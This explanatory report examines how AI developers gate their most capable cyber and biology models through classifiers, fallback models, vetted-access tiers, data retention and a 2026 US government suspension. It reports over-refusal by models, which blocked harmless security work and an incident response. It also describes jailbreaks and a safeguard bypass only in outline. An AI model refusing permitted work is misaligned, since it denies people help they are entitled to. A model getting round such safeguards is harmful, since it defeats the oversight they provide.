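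When users get a notice of the replacement, they know that a poor answer came from Opus. Without one, they can't tell a deliberate limit from a real weakness, so their tests of the public version become a less reliable guide to the restricted one.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arranges requests from clearly benign ones to clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Ambiguous requests, which could serve either attack or defence, are in the middle. The classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as the benign requests closest to the ambiguous ones.

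With this margin, the classifier will probably still block a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is. If someone gets a request slightly past the classifier, the content they obtain will probably come from the margin, where it is harmless.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives (harmless requests that the classifier blocks) to frustrate people, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

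The most extreme case was biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Beneficial and dangerous biology are hard to separate. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

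The boundary has moved several times since then:

- **June:** After a dispute with the US government over Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
- **August:** Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained it. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help with lab results and school biology, but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.
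- **September:** Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Part of September's improvement came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still redirect exploit writing, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

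Anthropic's test results support drawing the line between finding flaws and writing exploits. In one test on open-source software, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 identified a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5, a cheaper public model, in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade of exploit, which takes control of what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with only four for Opus 5. Letting the public use Fable to find flaws therefore seems to give attackers little that Opus 5 didn't already offer, but letting the public use it to write exploits would give attackers a lot.

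### Where the two versions differ

Anthropic publishes a single score for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on most benchmarks, and a separate score for Mythos 5.2 where safeguards affect the result. The table also includes Mythos 5.1, released two months earlier, and Opus 5.5, a model outside the Mythos class.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% | Not given | 58.7% |
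| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| Cybersecurity (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% without safeguards |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

The difference on Terminal-Bench-Science is only 0.7 points. Anthropic attributes it to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, but it could easily be chance, because the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model when Anthropic ran the same benchmark in September.

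In the 5.1 generation, every cybersecurity evaluation Anthropic tried triggered the classifiers, and Opus 4.8 did the tasks instead. Fable's results were therefore nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which is the model a buyer of the public version gets for tasks of this kind. The missing Fable scores don't mean that Fable scores zero.

The gap between the tiers can therefore grow even when Anthropic doesn't tighten anything. Mythos gained almost 15 points on CyScenarioBench between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while blocked requests to Fable kept going to the same old model. The restricted tier's lead over other Claude models is less stable. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on all three of the specialist tests in the table. (Anthropic also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but each company's score comes from different tasks, so the comparison says little.)

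Safeguards can also lower scores in subjects they aren't meant to cover. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributed the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A five-point loss would matter to most coding customers, and they would not have learned of it if Anthropic had published only the Mythos score.

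### OpenAI's version of the split

OpenAI tightens or loosens GPT-6 Astra's safeguards depending on the customer. Ordinary customers get a default version. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was trained to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Approved defenders get fuller access through Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI planned to open up after a trial with a small group of testers.

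Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's adversarial cybersecurity requests, which use techniques meant to get past the model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs safety classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards, so 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the whole system. The test also does not measure how often Astra refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

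Astra also has a monitor that watches for actions the user didn't authorise. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also delay some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

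### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that users send 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 19,980 | 20,970 |
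| Answered | 10 | 979,020 | 979,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Share of blocks that are correct = 990 ÷ 20,970 ≈ 4.7%

The classifier blocks about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one, even though it handles 98% of harmless requests correctly. Cutting its false positive rate from 2% to 0.8% would reduce the wrong blocks from 19,980 to 7,992, but still only 11% of blocks would be correct.

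The same arithmetic applies if the developer widens the safety margin until the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4% of the others. It then stops nine more harmful requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or 2,220 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If every wrong block wastes five minutes, users lose 185 hours for each extra harmful request stopped. That loss is easily justified if the request would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but absurd if it would have produced a crude attack that any other model could write.

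If only ten in a million requests from vetted users are harmful, the original classifier wrongly blocks about 2,000 requests for each one it blocks correctly. It would probably do worse in practice, because a security team's everyday work looks much more suspicious than most people's. This is a strong argument for lifting safeguards for users a developer has good reason to trust, as long as the vetting works.

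At launch, Anthropic put the share of Fable sessions that trigger a fallback at fewer than 5%. This figure doesn't show how many blocks in actual use are mistakes, because it counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests, and doesn't separate justified blocks from wrong ones.

### Who bears the cost

Correct blocks mostly benefit strangers who never learn that they were at risk. Mistaken blocks harm a much smaller group, which includes many of the defenders the developers most want to help. SC Media collected complaints from security specialists after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model refused even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

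These anecdotes are from the first days, and the September changes were meant to fix such problems. Professional biologists have a more lasting problem, because Anthropic deliberately keeps their research and drug development away from Fable unless they get into its access programme.

When Fable 5 returned in July with its extra classifier, some programmers got worse results without knowing why, and users insisted that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to show that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had warned on 30 June that the classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often.

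#### Keeping customers' data

Customers may also have to give up some privacy. In June Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or greater capability be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers. The company said it would use the stored data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

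The rule exists because a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Stored traffic lets Anthropic look for such attacks later. It also helps the company find false positives, so even customers who dislike the rule may get better safeguards.

A law firm or hospital may be unable to accept those terms even if its work is harmless. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for such cases. The system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated checks on it there. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn.

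The transitional terms are stricter for the restricted version. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention until the new system is ready, but for Mythos 5.2 this exception covers only eligible members of the cybersecurity access programme who already have zero retention. Stricter terms make sense for Mythos 5.2 because it has fewer blocks, so more of the protection has to come from monitoring how people use it. They also mean that a security firm may have to let Anthropic store details of its clients' unfixed security flaws.

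### Withholding the model or training a specialist

Withholding a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids wrongly blocked requests only because nobody outside the programme can use the model. Few Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback, so withholding that model would have denied most users its help with no obvious gain in safety.

The public can't defeat safeguards on a model it can't reach, which is one large advantage of withholding. In the shared-model design, a single layer of safeguards separates every Fable customer from the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to use chemical or biological weapons.

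The safeguards have held up fairly well in tests. Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. By September Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and it described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but possible. A developer that isn't confident its safeguards are at least this strong should probably not release the model to the public.

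A developer can instead train a separate specialist model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. If the public model's safeguards fail, attackers get that model's abilities but not the specialist's additional ones. However, the developer has to train and test another model.

A separate specialist model also works only if the dangerous skill comes from the specialist training, and often it doesn't. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company had not explicitly trained the model for this, yet Mythos-class models beat AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. Leaving the specialist training out of a public model would not have removed that ability, so the public model would still have needed safeguards.

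Anthropic has also built a narrower product, Claude Security, on the restricted version. It now runs on Mythos 5.2, and it scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It was available to every Claude Enterprise customer when Anthropic moved it to Mythos 5.1 in September. The product limits what these customers can ask Mythos to do, so they get some of the model's defensive value without direct access to it. Defenders who need Mythos for other work still have to apply for access.

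## Choosing who gets the restricted version

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, security teams could not apply for Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked about 50 organisations itself. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had application forms, published requirements and several levels of approval. An independent researcher could hope to get Mythos 5.2, with some of its safeguards relaxed, within days. But the companies still decide who gets access, and rejected applicants can do very little about it.

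### From invitations to applications

Anthropic named some of its first partners, including many of the big technology companies, but two weeks later there was still no full list, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Organisations outside the programme spent about two months lobbying to join, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

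The criteria became clearer in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

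This criterion depends on how many people rely on an organisation's code, which can have little to do with its size. A non-profit with three programmers could meet it if most phones contain its software, while a large retailer that writes software only for itself might not. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it estimated the number of people, so an organisation it left out could not tell how far short it had fallen.

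OpenAI took applications much earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders some of OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals, and Red adds models trained for cybersecurity.

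Anthropic already had an application scheme for its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October it extended the scheme to Mythos and divided it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Programme | Who can get in | What the developer looks at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations Anthropic selects | Harm an attack on their code could do, and their own security | Anthropic, working with the US government on expansion |
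| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, type of work, account security | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus proof of professional security testing | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same, plus authority to test critical systems | Anthropic, with the US government |
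| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | The same, with stronger verification | OpenAI |

Which tier a user gets can matter more than whether they get into the programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the separate screening systems around the model, but the model's own training still makes it refuse such requests. Blue therefore helps with everyday defence but does almost nothing for someone whose job is to write exploits.

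Blue users are also still waiting for the fuller access to GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI planned to give them after its trial. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the trial's testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but that OpenAI declined to name the others. According to OpenAI, Blue users still got Astra with its standard safeguards in November, and only Red users got fewer refusals. Anthropic is more generous, since even its lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, though not for developing exploits.

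Biologists have had a slower start. In August, Anthropic was still setting up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 with its biology safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's comparable scheme, described in *Trusted access for biology research*, requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf.

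### What applicants have to prove

Both companies mainly check identity when individuals apply. Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the applicant's security work. OpenAI checks a government ID and runs know-your-customer checks, like those a bank runs on new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device the user needs to sign in.

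These checks can't reveal what somebody intends to do, but they make a ban harder to evade, because a person who misuses the model can't simply return with a new email address. The security key protects against criminals taking over the accounts of people who passed the checks honestly. OpenAI says on its application form that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic asks for much more evidence at the Red Team level, where users may run trial attacks and write exploits. A security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs all of the following:

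- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

A talented team that founded its company last month can still get access, but only if it already has a track record, such as a published discovery. Anthropic also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices. These requirements favour established firms, though a small firm can meet them, and they are reasonable for a tier that lets users build attack tools.

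#### When the answer is no

Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information. It aims to respond within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic's published rules describe no appeal to anyone else.

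OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants get another attempt. Companies have a decent reason to keep identity checks secret, because explaining why a fake passport failed would help the forger. That reason is weaker when a company has judged that a team's work isn't important or professional enough, because an honest applicant needs to know what to fix.

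Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI's contract for organisations lets it suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI once removed Daybreak Blue access from a group of individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

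### Why larger programmes need more monitoring

Choosing users carefully works best when there are few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation independently has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone misuse its access.

Chance of at least one misuse = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations

| Organisations | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
|---|---|
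| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale some attackers will get access however good the vetting is, so a developer has to notice misuse quickly and stop it.

Both companies have added controls to help with this. Anthropic stores most members' data and limits the number of Red Team and Specialized users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose that access until it removes the extra people. Under the June rules in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI asked customers to reserve a whole account or workspace for internal security work. Customers can now switch Daybreak on for particular employees and projects, and it is off by default.

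Glasswing's first weeks showed why such controls matter. Outsiders from a Discord group got into Mythos Preview on its first day, reportedly by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions. They used it for weeks, apparently to build simple websites, and Anthropic was still investigating when Bloomberg reported the story. They seem to have done no damage, but a more dangerous group could have got in the same way.

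### Vendors, individuals and volunteers

Inviting a few large software vendors can quickly protect many people. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Vendors also have lawyers, security staff and a reputation to lose. But a developer that relies on invitations will mostly choose organisations it already knows and miss the specialists in less familiar software whom Schneier and Lie wanted to include.

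An open application process can reach these specialists, but it takes more staff time and creates more chances to approve the wrong person. It also helps only people who apply before they need access, since even a two-day approval would be slow for a company with an intruder in its systems. Forlini reported that during the July attack by OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

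The case for admitting individuals is strong because many people who maintain important open-source software work alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals at the lower access levels but reserve exploit development for organisations, which can supervise staff and take legal responsibility for them. OpenAI's contract requires organisations to pay third-party claims that arise when someone uses their access in breach of the terms. This gives organisations a useful incentive to supervise people, but few individuals could afford to pay such claims.

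But access to the model may not be the most useful help for volunteer maintainers already overloaded with reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software and automate parts of the work. The fund gives out Claude credits, which organisations can use to produce patches but not to pay volunteers for reviewing them. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

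### Security firms that compete for access

Axios called the two developers cybersecurity's "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security companies can use the best tools. A firm without access may find fewer flaws than a rival that has it, however good its staff are. Some companies now advertise that they have been approved. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into small protected zones, announced that it was the first company in its field to publicise its place in Anthropic's programme.

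Getting approved is only the first step for a firm that works for clients. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers a company's own code and systems, and each service or product for customers needs another application. Anthropic will consider two arrangements:

- **A managed service.** The firm's staff use Claude and give clients finished work that they have reviewed.
- **A restricted product.** Customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only at the Defense level.

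It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work, and has a separate partner programme for firms with customers. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that OpenAI opened its two tiers to approved security providers in August, including for managed services.

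Anthropic set these limits because it thinks direct access carries the greatest risk. Someone who can talk to Mythos can try to steer it towards an attack, whereas a patch or a security alert gives its recipient much less help with one. The argument is sound, and sharing patches and alerts lets far more people benefit from the model than could safely have direct access to it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access. It sells Claude Security, its own tool for finding flaws, while deciding which other firms may build on Mythos. On 21 August it switched Claude Security to Mythos 5 and said that Mythos would be "coming soon" to its partners' tools. Anthropic may have found its own product easier to secure, but a rival waiting for approval cannot check this and would have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to review the decision.

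### Public agencies left out at first

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but its first partners did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US critical infrastructure and is one of the main organisations that coordinate defenders. The National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence as well as defending government systems, was reportedly already using Mythos. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration at the time, which may have complicated matters.

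Developers later gave governments more attention. By June, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios. OpenAI now has a separate version of Trusted Access for government missions and says no one may use it for offensive operations.

Anthropic also offered up to $15 million in Claude credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, as Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reported. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and the programme included weekly technical training. If every award were that large, the credits would cover 150 governments. The training may be more useful than the credits to a town with only one IT manager.

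### Users outside the United States

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argued that Glasswing was an early sign of a lasting change, in which people outside a small American circle get the best models late or in limited forms. He gave three causes:

1. **Security.** Developers worry about misuse, and also about distillation by competitors. Both worries lead to stricter checks on customers.
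2. **Computing capacity.** Software companies can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but each additional AI user takes up scarce chips. A large foreign market therefore has less bargaining power than it would with ordinary software.
3. **The US government.** Once officials have a say in who gets access, they may use it to win concessions on trade or other matters.

Leicht's second argument looks weaker now than when he made it. He expected a successor to Mythos to cost more, but Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. The saving per task could be smaller if the newer model uses more tokens, and low prices don't guarantee enough chips for everyone. However, most foreign defenders lack access for reasons other than price.

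He was more accurate about the US government. The June order led Anthropic to switch off its new models. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, while international Glasswing partners had to wait, DIGIT reported. On 1 September, three months after publicising its partners in more than 15 countries, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. It was coordinating with the government to admit more in the US and abroad.

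Foreign users have had a better chance of getting access since the October changes. Anthropic's published requirements for the cyber programme don't mention nationality, and the company accepts national identity cards. It now describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted defenders and life scientists in general. But OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it won't make exceptions for people where Daybreak is unavailable.

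Leicht suggests that allied countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A company that broke the agreement would be left with an expensive data centre and no power. If the US government tried to make companies break their agreements, he expects they would lobby against it. Lobbying might work in a trade dispute, but it seems much less likely to work when officials believe that national security is at stake, which is when a foreign hospital or bank would most need the guarantee.

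### Differential access, and two test cases

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a more systematic way to make these choices in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a year before Glasswing. It calls the strategy differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It sets out three approaches, from least to most restrictive:

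- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer offers them widely and encourages defenders to use them.
- **Manage access.** For riskier ones, it adjusts access according to who the user is and what they need.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous, it refuses everyone except a small number of trusted defenders.

The choice depends on what the model can do and on the defender's role and maturity, meaning how well the defender can use and protect the capability. Even under the strictest approach, the institute wants some defenders to have access so they can prepare for attackers who obtain a similar capability.

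Two examples are a hypothetical company with 20 employees that makes scheduling software for 60 hospitals, and a central bank outside the United States that runs its country's payment system. Anthropic's current products roughly fit the scheme.

| Task | Approach | Hospital-software company | Foreign central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in its own source code | Promote | Public Fable 5.2 | Public Fable 5.2 |
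| Confirming flaws and investigating break-ins | Manage | Defense Access | Defense Access |
| Running trial attacks on its own systems | Manage, with stricter checks | Hire an approved testing firm | Red Team Access |
| High-risk attacks on payment infrastructure | Deny by default | None | Specialized Access |

The hospital company would almost certainly have failed Glasswing's 100-million-person test, although an attack on its software could stop operations in 60 hospitals. Its role makes it important, but it has nobody who could use an exploit-writing model well, so it would gain most from help with patching. It could get Defense Access if it improves its account security, since Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and ban long-lived access keys from 15 December. With that approval, the company could work on its own code, but it would need separate permission to test the hospitals'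 networks for them.

The central bank, by contrast, has a vital role and probably a capable security team. Anthropic lists infrastructure for transfers between banks as an example of what Specialized Access is for. But Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government. The bank would have to explain which activities it can't do with Red Team Access, and so might reveal to a foreign government which weaknesses in its payment system worry it most.

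The data Anthropic stores could be just as sensitive, because it might include flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet. A cautious bank might stop at Red Team Access, or wait until it can keep the data in storage it controls. It would also need a plan for losing the model at short notice, which happened to Glasswing's foreign partners in June.

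## When a government decides who gets access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to give the US government early access to their most capable models. Ten days later his administration barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off. A developer deciding how far to cooperate has to consider that it may still face an export ban if it declines a voluntary review.

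### The order of 2 June

Under agreements with developers, the US government's CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House also began to influence who could use it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026) that Anthropic had apparently asked for permission to share the model with more infrastructure companies, and that the White House had refused. He saw no formal process or legal authority behind the refusal.

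Roll Call (2026) reported that the administration considered making reviews mandatory and then dropped the idea. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. In late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. R&D World reported that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30.

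The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cybersecurity abilities, and set a threshold. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
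2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

These provisions give agencies no authority to require a licence or permit before a release. Another part of the order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's first round mostly did not include organisations of these kinds.

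The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The partners would then have the model for some time before the public did, and the order doesn't limit how long. Mythos Preview's partners had their model for 63 days before Fable 5 came out, so a full 30-day government review beforehand would have made the total wait about three months.

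Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models to do well on its tests, and foreign intelligence services from learning which abilities worry the NSA most. But it also prevents anyone outside the process from disputing the NSA's threshold, whereas anyone can read OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" model and argue about whether Astra meets it. Developers see the results only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company that the government leaves out can't sue under the order, which, like most executive orders, creates no enforceable rights.

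Although the process is voluntary, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. It also warned that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

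At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a US directive under export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The directive required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

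Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. The government was worried about hostile users, and it could vet a hundred organisations much more easily than it could vet Fable's public users.

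#### What evidence the government had

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and officials had by then given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

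Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. The report also contained code that showed how to exploit one of them, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the ban did not deprive foreign attackers of any capability shown in the report, because they could have used a Chinese model instead.

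Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but some outside opinion supported it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

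The government's position still has some merit. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities. When somebody gets past the safeguards within days of launch, officials can't be sure that a variation on the method won't unlock something much worse than it has so far. That risk would justify an urgent investigation, and perhaps a short pause during it.

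It is a weaker justification for imposing a ban before showing the developer the evidence. Anthropic could have run its comparison with other models first, and officials could then have asked whether the technique reached anything more dangerous. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and it could probably have started that work without a ban.

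The government acted quickly, which helps if a danger is real. A process with hearings and written reasons might have taken weeks, while attackers could have used a serious jailbreak within hours. But lifting the ban took much longer than imposing it, and a mistaken decision affected every customer in the meantime.

Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can meet a standard of perfect safeguards. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop almost all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, based on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score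 low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are correct. However, the scale would not settle who does the scoring, which was the main disagreement in June.

#### Whether a company can enforce a nationality rule

The directive restricted access by citizenship, not location, so it barred a French engineer living in California but not an American on holiday in Paris. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so Anthropic would have needed identity documents from the users of a product that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. Its business customers would also have had to block their own foreign employees from using the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

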